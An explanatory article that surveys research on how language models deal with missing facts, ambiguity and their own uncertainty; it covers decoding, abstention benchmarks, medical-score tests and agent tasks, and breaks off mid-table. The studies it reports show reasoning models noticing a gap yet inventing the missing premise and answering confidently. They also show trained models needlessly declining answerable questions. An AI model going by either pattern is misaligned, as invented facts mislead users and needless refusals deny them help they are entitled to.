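# How Language Models Handle Incomplete Information, Approximate Constraints and Their Own Uncertainty

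## How a language model produces an answer, and what can be uncertain about it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, an instruction or half a document, it calculates which pieces of text are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Many of the questions people ask them have no single right answer as worded, because the user has left out a fact, used an approximate term such as "soon" or "about 200 words", or asked for a random number. Other questions are about subjects that the training text barely covered. The model usually still gives one fluent answer, and a reader who sees only that answer can't tell whether the alternatives were very unlikely or almost as likely.

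The model does assign probabilities to those alternatives as it computes an answer, and much of the research on how models handle incomplete information starts with those probabilities.

### Tokens, scores and temperature

A model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual size as 50,000 to 200,000.

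At each step the model takes all the text so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has already written, and computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. (Engineers call these scores logits.) The scores can be negative and they don't add up to anything in particular, so a formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. Lowering T widens the gaps between the scaled scores, which concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising T spreads probability more evenly.

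The decoder, a piece of software around the model, then picks a token. With sampling, it draws one at random, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about 30% of draws. With greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. Putting T = 0 into the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software that offers a temperature of zero usually switches to greedy decoding, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Even at that setting, hosted services can return different outputs for the same input, as Atil, Aykent and colleagues documented in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024).

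Suppose a question has two candidate answers, each one token long, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, and every other token scores too low to matter. The relative probability of the two answers depends only on the gap between their scores and the temperature T. The first answer is exp(0.1 / T) times as likely as the second, a ratio of 1.105 at T = 1 and 2.718 at T = 0.1.

| Setting | First answer (score 2.0) | Second answer (score 1.9) |
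|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| T = 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| T = 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Greedy decoding | every time | never |

Someone who asks the model this question 1,000 times at temperature 1 will get the second answer about 475 times. Greedy decoding uses the same scores but always picks the answer with the higher one, so the same person would get the first answer all 1,000 times. They may well conclude that the model is sure of it, although they would get the same result whether the scores were nearly equal, as they are here, or 20 and 1.

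The decoding method can also determine whether a model ever asks for help. Hydari and Iqbal describe a toy customer-service system with four possible next steps after a message about a refund. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for escalating the case, 14.2% for asking a clarifying question and 1.9% for denying the request. The probability of the clarifying question drops to 4.3% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 21.4% at temperature 2. Greedy decoding would never select the question, because it always takes the most probable step. The numbers are artificial, but the arithmetic is the same in a real model.

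Most answers are many tokens long. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. A model's output distribution for a prompt is made up of the probabilities of all the texts it could produce. This distribution is too large to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of only 20 tokens. Researchers therefore usually estimate the distribution by giving the model the same prompt repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears.

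Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable text in this distribution either. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it maximizes only the probability of the next token. The most probable first token can lead to a less probable full text. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each full text has probability 0.30. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that full text has probability 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it starts with A.

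Token probabilities are harder to interpret for reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the chain can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and the company's programming interface doesn't show them. By the time the chain ends in "so the total is 12", the token "12" has a probability close to one, even if an earlier step nearly went the other way. The important uncertainty is in how much the answer varies across chains, and the token probabilities of the final answer can fail to reflect this variation at all.

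Outsiders often can't see those probabilities. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them, although one contributor got some from GPT-5.1. Another thread, *GPT-5 models*, includes an error message stating that a small GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many developers' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. For models like these, the main method left is to ask the same question repeatedly.

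### Four things that can be uncertain

Someone asks how much paint a bedroom needs but doesn't give the room's size. They know the size or can measure it, so one question would get the missing information.

Uncertainty from real chance is different because more information cannot reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, which no extra context or training data would let a model predict with more than 50% accuracy. The right response depends on what the person wants. A model asked to toss a coin should answer heads half the time and tails half the time, but a good model asked for the probability of heads should answer 50% every time.

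A vague word can be read in several ways even when all the facts are known. Two people who agree on the distance, the weather and the luggage can still disagree about whether a 20-minute walk to the station is "far", and someone who asks whether it is far may not have a precise limit in mind.

Finally, the model may lack the information it needs. The year a small town's bridge opened is a fixed fact, and the question is clear, but the training text may never have included the year, in which case someone would have to look it up.

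The machine-learning literature usually works with two categories instead of four. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the data, and learning cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. The coin and the bridge fit easily, but the paint question doesn't, and researchers disagree about which category such cases belong in. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) counts ambiguous phrases as aleatoric. In *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Verma and colleagues treat the uncertainty from a prompt that lacks information as epistemic, because it shrinks when the user adds relevant information. They prove this for an idealized model that has perfectly learned how prompts map to the ideas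 behind them. Once the prompt is complete, the remaining variation in responses comes from different wordings of the same response and from the imperfections of real models.

Much of this disagreement seems to be about who could reduce the uncertainty. A model can't learn the dimensions of a stranger's bedroom from more training data, but the stranger can supply them in one sentence. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models. For practical purposes that looks right, since it makes sense to ask for a missing fact, but to answer a question about a coin toss by giving the odds or tossing the coin.

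### The same probabilities from different causes

Nothing in a pair of probabilities records where they came from. Take the 52.5% and 47.5% from the worked example and attach them to five invented requests:

| Request | Two leading answers | Why the probability splits | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much paint does my bedroom need? | 5 litres / 10 litres | Missing fact | Asking for the size of the room |
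| Toss a coin for me. | Heads / Tails | Real chance | Nothing; the split is close to what the user wants |
| Is a 20-minute walk far? | Yes / No | Vague word | Asking what the user means, or naming the reading |
| When did the town's bridge open? | 1931 / 1932 | The model's own ignorance | Looking it up, or giving no date |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris / It's Paris | Two wordings of one answer | Nothing |

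The uncertainty in the last row is harmless, and researchers have made the most progress on it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example with three answers at probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the probability is split mainly between two cities. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", Paris has 90% of it. Entropy, a standard measure of spread that equals zero when one answer takes all the probability, is 0.94 in both cases. The paper's method samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, adds up the probabilities within each group, and computes the entropy over groups. This gives 0.94 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

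Grouping removes only differences in wording. "5 litres" and "10 litres" remain two groups, as do "1931" and "1932", and the resulting score can be the same for both pairs.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. They ran 16 methods of measuring uncertainty on five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, and checked how well each method's score separated good responses from bad ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.64 on the clear questions with one answer, 0.43 on the questions with several valid answers, and 0.45 on a mixture of clear and incomplete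 questions. The three tests use different questions, so the size of the drop is a little uncertain, but all 16 methods scored lower on the second and third tests than on the first.

The two drops have opposite causes. When a question has several valid answers, the model divides the probability among them, so each of N equally good answers gets only 1/N, and the methods wrongly count that spread as ignorance. With incomplete questions, the spread was often too small. The models almost never asked for clarification. They answered one reading of the question and gave much the same answer each time, and the uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. So a wide spread has many possible causes, and a narrow one doesn't show that the question was complete. Goloburda and colleagues left out reasoning models, which may behave differently.

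### Terms for questions, answers and limits

A question or task is underspecified if it lacks information needed to determine a single right answer, as the paint question does. A model abstains when it withholds a definite answer and instead says that the answer is unknown, points out what is missing, or asks for it. Both "I don't know" and "How big is the room?" count as abstention.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, and about 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The model can state its confidence in its reply, or researchers can compute it from probabilities. They can measure calibration with several different scores. A well-calibrated model can still often be wrong, as long as its confidence is low on the kinds of questions it often gets wrong.

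Users also set constraints on the output. A hard constraint is a condition that an output either meets or fails, such as "the reply must be valid JSON" (a strict format for data). Software can enforce some of these during decoding. One method is grammar-constrained decoding, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines as leaving only the tokens that keep the text valid under a given grammar. A soft constraint is a condition that an output can meet to a degree, and a developer expresses it as a score or weight on each output. "Keep it friendly" is a soft constraint, and "about 200 words" is probably best read as one too. A distributional constraint concerns the proportions across many outputs, so no single output can meet or break it. An example is that half of the doctors in 100 generated stories should be women.

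### How training shapes the probabilities

Developers train a model in stages, and much of the evidence on uncertainty comes from comparing a model before and after one of them.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, according to Barolo, mostly from the web. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each token that came next. Ideally, the model's probabilities end up matching the frequencies in the text, which can differ from those in the world. If 70% of the coin tosses in the training text came up heads, a perfectly pretrained model would give heads a probability of 70%. Pretraining also stops at some date. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. A model that has gone through only this stage is a base model, and it will continue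 a question with another question as readily as with an answer.

Instruction tuning fixes that. Developers continue the training on examples of requests paired with good responses, so that the model learns to respond. If nearly all of the responses are immediate answers, the model sees few examples of when to ask a question first.

In preference training, people, or sometimes another model, compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic version, a separate model learns to predict these choices. Its predictions serve as a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward does not require the language model's probabilities to match frequencies. If raters prefer one style of answer 60% of the time, the model earns the highest reward by always using that style. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model,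 and only this penalty limits the tendency.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program replaces the raters. The model works on problems such as mathematics with known solutions or code with tests, and gets a reward when the program verifies that its result is right. This stage produces much of the long step-by-step work of reasoning models. With the simplest reward, a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If the developer subtracts a point for each wrong answer, guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

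## Questions with a missing fact: AbstentionBench and later tests

A dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight and asks a language model how much to give. A 10 kg dog needs 50 mg and a 30 kg dog needs 150 mg, so the answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't given. A model that replies with one number has assumed a weight, and the owner may not realize it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a large test of whether models recognize such questions.

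A good reply could ask for the weight or explain the calculation and leave the last step to the owner. The test counts both as abstention, even though the second answers part of the question.

### How AbstentionBench works

The researchers, who work at Meta, reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept those in which at least some questions call for abstention. The collection has 20 datasets, including three that they adapted themselves, and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They sorted the questions into six scenarios, which can overlap. The examples in this table are invented.

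| Scenario | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | How many species will exist in the year 5000? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Australia join the European Union? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won last night's match? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is it better to live in a city or a village? |
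| Underspecified context | The background lacks a needed detail | A train leaves at 9:00. When does it arrive? |
| Underspecified intent | The question itself is unclear | How far is Springfield? |

One of the three adapted datasets, GSM8K-Abstain, is based on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. The researchers selected the problems that give some background before the final question and made a copy of each with only the question left. An invented problem in the same style might read, "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70. How many rolls are left?" The altered copy would contain only "How many rolls are left?" They did the same with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and with the mathematics parts of MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The complete originals stay in the test, so a model can't do well on every measure by refusing to answer everything.

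The models answer in free text, so Kirichenko and colleagues had another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each question and response and judge whether the response counted as abstention. It was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. Because roughly one judgement in eight was wrong, a gap of a few points between two models doesn't mean much.

The main measure is abstention recall, which is how often a model abstains when a question calls for it. The researchers also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, but they concentrated on recall because precision was generally high.

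### Bigger models were not better at it

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama, all from 2024. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a dataset of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing patient information.

Model size made almost no difference. Average recall hardly changed between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, was among the best overall. Models that got more answers right were not reliably better at abstaining. On GSM8K-Abstain, the models that solved more of the complete problems also tended to abstain more on the incomplete ones, but on questions about recent events, the more accurate models tended to abstain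 less.

Training mattered more. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each training stage, so Kirichenko and colleagues could measure each stage's effect separately. Instruction tuning and preference training raised abstention in most scenarios. The exception was underspecified context, the scenario closest to the dog question, where recall fell sharply during instruction tuning. The researchers suspect that the training examples contained too few questions with missing background. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, then lowered abstention further, which fits a reward that favors guessing over abstaining.

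Reasoning models get much more training of this last kind, or learn from the outputs of models that did. To isolate its effect, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics, where such models usually improve, and they often made up the missing background and gave a definite answer.

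Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning training, but a later comparison supports it. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs, including recent versions of Qwen and Olmo. Overall, the ordinary models did better on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones, while the reasoning models did worse on them, even though the prompt warned the models that information might be missing.

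More thinking time did not reverse the decline in abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and forced it to give a final answer. With a larger budget, the model solved more of the complete problems, but its abstention recall didn't improve on GSM8K-Abstain and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. The distilled DeepSeek model followed the same pattern. Results for o1 were mixed, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how o1's effort setting works.

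### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The reasoning trace, the model's chain of intermediate steps, shows where the extra tokens go. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information. The model generated thousands of tokens over several minutes, then answered 2.

Fan and colleagues say that a set of premises and a question form a missing-premise problem if the full set gives exactly one valid answer and removing a premise leaves either none or more than one. Some of their problems were formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). Others attached the wrong question to a story, so that a problem about cookies ended by asking about pencils. They also removed a single number from each of 582 GSM8K problems, a subtler change than deleting the whole background, and people checked that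 the problems could no longer be solved.

On those 582 problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,246 tokens on average, compared with 1,226 for the complete originals. For most of the reasoning models, a missing premise made responses two to four times longer. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, wrote about 200 tokens either way. It abstained on 46.9% of the incomplete problems, compared with 16.5% for DeepSeek-R1. But o1 abstained on 55.7%, more than any of the ordinary models in the comparison, so reasoning training doesn't have to reduce abstention. OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training, which probably matter a lot.

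Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models frequently noticed early that information was missing but did not settle on that conclusion. The traces grew long as the models reread the question, guessed at what the user had meant, tried a value and started to doubt it. Tsvilodub and colleagues later found that, in their own models, the first sentence about missing information appeared within roughly the first quarter of the trace.

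People don't seem to need extra time for incomplete questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed 83 volunteers' responses to a small set of answerable and unanswerable questions. The volunteers took about as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, and they recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did. They still made mistakes, especially in mathematics, where they were better at identifying answerable problems than unanswerable ones. They had seen an example of each type beforehand, which probably helped.

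A trace can contain doubt even when the model hasn't found a real gap. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge read the traces as well as the final answers, it counted more responses as abstentions, but more of these were wrong. Some models' traces express doubt about nearly everything. The developers of s1.1, for example, trained it to write "Wait" and recheck its work.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner measurement in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They report that a selection of open and closed models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions. They call these frontier models, although the lowest figure belongs to a fairly small open one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For two open models, they also had a judge determine separately whether the reasoning trace explicitly recognized missing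 information and whether the final answer abstained.

For every 100 underspecified questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking noted in its reasoning trace that information was missing in about 53. It abstained on about 21 of these and gave a definite answer to the other 32. The smaller DeepSeek model noted the problem in about 45 cases and abstained in about 19.

A model can fail to recognize that a fact is missing, or recognize it and answer anyway, and these two faults need different remedies. If the Qwen model had abstained whenever it recognized a missing fact, it would have abstained two and a half times as often, but it would still have answered 47 of the 100 questions without any sign of having recognized the problem.

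Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training rewards favour definite, confident responses, which could explain why a model still answers after identifying a missing fact. Their hypothesis is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it by training a large model from the start and changing only the reward for abstaining.

### What the Arctic test adds

Most of the models above are now old. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. Their method also exposes a weakness of abstention recall, since a model can score high on it just by abstaining often.

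Their test has 194 multiple-choice questions, each about a finding from a research paper on the Arctic. In one version, the options are the right answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaces the right one. Each model answered both versions three times. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model abstained.

| Model | Right answer present | Right answer removed | Change in points |
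|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |

The abstention rate would go from 0% to 100% for a model that knew every answer and always noticed when it was missing, and would be the same in both columns for a model that abstained without regard to the options. The changes here range from 1.5 to 11.1 points, and only those for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra remain statistically significant after a correction for testing eight models. Astra abstained 74% of the time when the right answer was removed and 63% of the time when it was present, so the 74% figure alone would make Astra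 look better at detecting a missing answer than it is. Most of the difference between Astra and Sol therefore comes from how readily each model abstains, whether or not the right answer is present.

Some of those abstentions may be reasonable, because the questions are about obscure findings and a model that doesn't know the finding has a good reason to abstain in both versions. The published rates allow a rough comparison. When the right answer was present, Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it answered, while Sol answered almost everything and was right about 58% of the time. Astra seems fairly good at answering only when it knows the answer, though it also abstains on some questions it could have got right.

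But this makes the result for questions with the right answer removed look worse. Astra answered 37% of the questions when the right option was listed, nearly always correctly, and picked an option 26% of the time when every option was wrong. If these were largely the same questions, Astra usually picked a false version of a finding it could identify when the correct version was listed. The wrong options may have made this error more likely, because most of them restate the finding with a different number, direction or place.

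The test is a limited guide to how models handle missing facts. It removes an answer from a list, but the question can still be answered from the research paper, so a model that fails this test might still ask for the dog's weight when a question omits it. Language models wrote and checked the questions, no Arctic scientist reviewed them, and nobody has measured how many contain errors.

### When a missing fact does not matter

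Abstaining whenever a fact is missing would also be wrong. A missing fact prevents an answer only if its possible values lead to different answers. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical scores, where anyone can check whether the missing fact changes the answer by adding up points.

One of them is CHADS2, which doctors use to estimate stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or brief stroke-like attack. A total of two or more means high risk.

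When some items are unknown, the method is to calculate the lowest total by assuming they are all absent, and the highest by assuming they are all present. If both totals fall on the same side of the threshold, the unknown items can't change the category. Watanabe and colleagues give the first two cases below, and the third is invented.

| Known about the patient | Not mentioned | Possible score | High risk? |
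|---|---|---|---|
| Age 65, earlier stroke | Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes | 2 to 5 | Yes |
| Age 65 | Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, earlier stroke | 0 to 5 | Cannot tell |
| Age 65, no stroke, heart failure or high blood pressure | Diabetes | 0 to 1 | No |

In the first case, the earlier stroke alone reaches the threshold. (The paper gives the range as 3 to 5, but its own point values give 2 to 5. The category is the same either way.) Asking about diabetes could change the score but not the decision. In the second case, the answer to the same question might change the decision.

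A physician wrote 188 cases of this sort for 16 medical scores. Watanabe and colleagues used them to test eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, limiting each model to the scores it had already explained correctly. The models could reply that the patient met the criterion, that the patient did not meet it, or that they were unable to determine it.

With complete information, every model was right at least 95% of the time. With a plain prompt, accuracy ranged from 71% for GPT-4o to 98% for Gemini 3 Pro when information was missing but the category could still be determined, and from 9% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick when the category depended on a missing item. The models sometimes abstained needlessly, but they answered prematurely much more often.

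A prompt warning that any error would have terrible consequences helped a little. GPT-5.2 rose from 9% to 30% on cases that nobody could settle, but fell from 90% to 83% on those it could have settled. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 60% to 68% with no loss. The researchers describe a trade-off between the two kinds of mistake, though the correlation behind this is weak and not statistically significant.

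In about three-quarters of the errors they analyzed, the model filled in a plausible value, often by treating a condition as absent because the case didn't mention it. People often read medical notes that way too, so the mistake is understandable, but this approach works poorly when the question is whether the notes contain enough information.

The most encouraging result came from a longer prompt that set out the steps (add up the known points, find the lowest and highest totals, compare them with the threshold) and included three worked examples from a related score. Accuracy rose to between 88% and 98% on the cases that depended on a missing item, and to between 89% and 98% on those that didn't. The models could evidently do the calculation when instructed, but mostly didn't do it otherwise. A patient typing in symptoms is unlikely to know which instructions to add.

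### Prompts, training and needless abstention

A general instruction takes less effort than a worked method and doesn't require the user to know the subject. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt (instructions that a developer puts before the conversation) describing when not to answer raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision. They doubt that the prompt addresses the underlying problem. Gu and colleagues tried a similar prompt, a few sentences long, which told the model to check first that it had all the necessary information. It raised the smaller DeepSeek model's abstention on underspecified questions from 18.6% to 52.7%, while the model still answered 99.6% of the complete ones.

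Gu and colleagues also trained models to do the check every time. In their method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model begins by writing a short assessment of the question and a verdict, answerable or unanswerable. After a verdict of unanswerable, it must stop and abstain. The developers first fine-tuned each model on 1,091 examples in this format, then used reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for following the format and for acting on its own verdict, with a separate reward for the result:

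| | Model abstains | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact missing | +1 | not possible | 0 |
| Question complete | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The scores in this table determine when a model should abstain. Let p be the probability that a fact is missing, and c the chance of a right answer if the question is complete. Abstaining scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and answering scores (1 − p)c, so abstaining is better when p is greater than (1 + c) / (2 + c). For a model that solves 90% of complete problems, the threshold is about 66%, so it should abstain only when it is fairly sure that something is missing. A model also gains nothing by abstaining on a complete problem merely because it is hard, since a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining scores −1. The training therefore addresses missing facts but not the model's own ignorance.

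A small extra reward depends on the length of the response. The model loses less for a shorter response when it fails to abstain on an underspecified question, and less for a longer response when it fails on a complete question. The table compares the results with those of the untrained models and the prompt.

| Model | Version | Recognizes missing fact | Abstains when fact is missing | Right on complete questions |
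|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| | With prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| | With prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After training, both models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they recognized a gap. Abstention is now limited by how well they recognize gaps, and Qwen was no better at this after training than with the prompt. Reinforcement learning with only the rewards in the small table, without requiring a verdict, produced abstention rates of 52.7% and 63.6%, about the same as the prompt alone.

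The trained models also abstain needlessly. The original models attempted every complete question, whereas the trained DeepSeek model declined 7.6% of them and the trained Qwen model 5.3%. Whether the training helps overall depends on how often users leave something out. If a needless refusal and an unsupported answer count as equally bad, the figures in the table imply that the trained versions do better overall only when more than about 7% of questions lack a needed fact. That seems very likely for a medical service where patients often omit their medication, but it is less clear for a tool that solves textbook exercises.

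Tsvilodub and colleagues used a reward that penalizes models for continuing to write after they identify missing information. The reward is 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n, where a is 1 for a correct response (including a correct abstention) and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. Suppose a model first notes in sentence 10 that a number is missing. If it then writes 30 more sentences before abstaining, its reward is 0.625. If it stops after two more sentences, its reward is 0.917. If it writes the same 30 sentences and makes up an answer, its reward is 0.125.

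The formula also unintentionally rewards a model for delaying the first mention. The researchers checked for this and found that the first mention stayed at about the same place or moved earlier.

They trained four small reasoning models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning traces became 44% shorter on average, and abstention improved, by 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the results section and by 14.7% according to the abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. A cruder reward that only penalized length lowered accuracy by 0.09, which suggests that where the reasoning stops matters as well as its length. Rewarding only correct responses, regardless of length, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by just 0.02, so the more complicated formula may mainly save tokens.

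Neither method guarantees a maximum error rate, and both sets of experiments used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Both also relied on questions that researchers had deliberately made unanswerable, in proportions they chose. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable, and a model trained this way may treat facts as missing more often than users omit them.

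## Incomplete instructions: when assistants and agents ask and when they guess

AbstentionBench gives a model the same credit for saying "I don't know" as for asking what is missing, but asking is usually more useful to someone who wants a result. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) measured how often models ask.

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset based on questions that people typed into a search engine. Of these, 575 are ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions of the story, and the start date of a television series can depend on the country. They asked ten models to answer each question and, separately, to say whether it was ambiguous.

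Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. When given only the question, a model typically answered more than 95% of the time. The two Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made the models ask even less often. The passages raised average accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but they cannot show which meaning the user intends, such as which Annie a question is about.

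All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The recognition figure slightly overstates the models' ability to spot ambiguity, because without the passages several of them also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. In the answering test, the models were asked for a direct answer, which discourages questions. A reply that named the actress in each version would count as an answer, although it might suit the user better than a question.

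Questions like these are common in the tests that developers use to measure factual knowledge. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a small open model to label questions from four well-known datasets. It labelled 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified. The model was wrong on about a quarter of the questions with known labels, so the lower figure could consist largely of mistakes. The question in the title comes from one of the datasets, which gives Manchester City as the answer. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which was arguably better, because the Championship is England's second division and Leicester has played there recently, while Manchester City has not.

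The researchers then had a model rewrite the underspecified questions to include the missing details. On Natural Questions, the dataset behind AmbigQA, GPT-4o's score for matching the expected answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%. These gains are an upper limit, because the rewriting model had seen the expected answers and may have added hints. But they suggest that some apparent gaps in knowledge are disagreements about what the question meant.

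### Agents with and without a way to ask

A wrong guess about Annie wastes a few seconds of the user's time. It can waste much more when software lets the model work as an agent, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser to carry out a task in many steps. The agent may do an hour of work based on its guess before the user sees any of it.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how much asking helps by removing details from tasks that agents could already do, at least in part. A language model splits the task description into pieces and sorts them into goals, constraints, inputs (such as which file to use) and context. It rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is and for how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). An essential file name that nobody could guess gets 1, while an essential output format that an agent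 might infer gets 0.5. The software then deletes one or two pieces.

Those ratings are guesses, so the researchers ran agents on each shortened task several times. They called the missing detail outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded without it. They also discarded deletions that created a different but complete task. For example, changing "find the users aged 18 to 34" to "find the users" leaves an agent with nothing to ask about.

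This produced 285 shortened tasks from three existing benchmarks. Five models attempted the tasks both with and without a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model played the user, answering questions about the deleted details and telling the agent to use its own judgement on everything else. The table covers two of the benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, which consists of real software problems, and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many online tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

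| Benchmark | Model | Complete task | Detail removed | Detail removed, can ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
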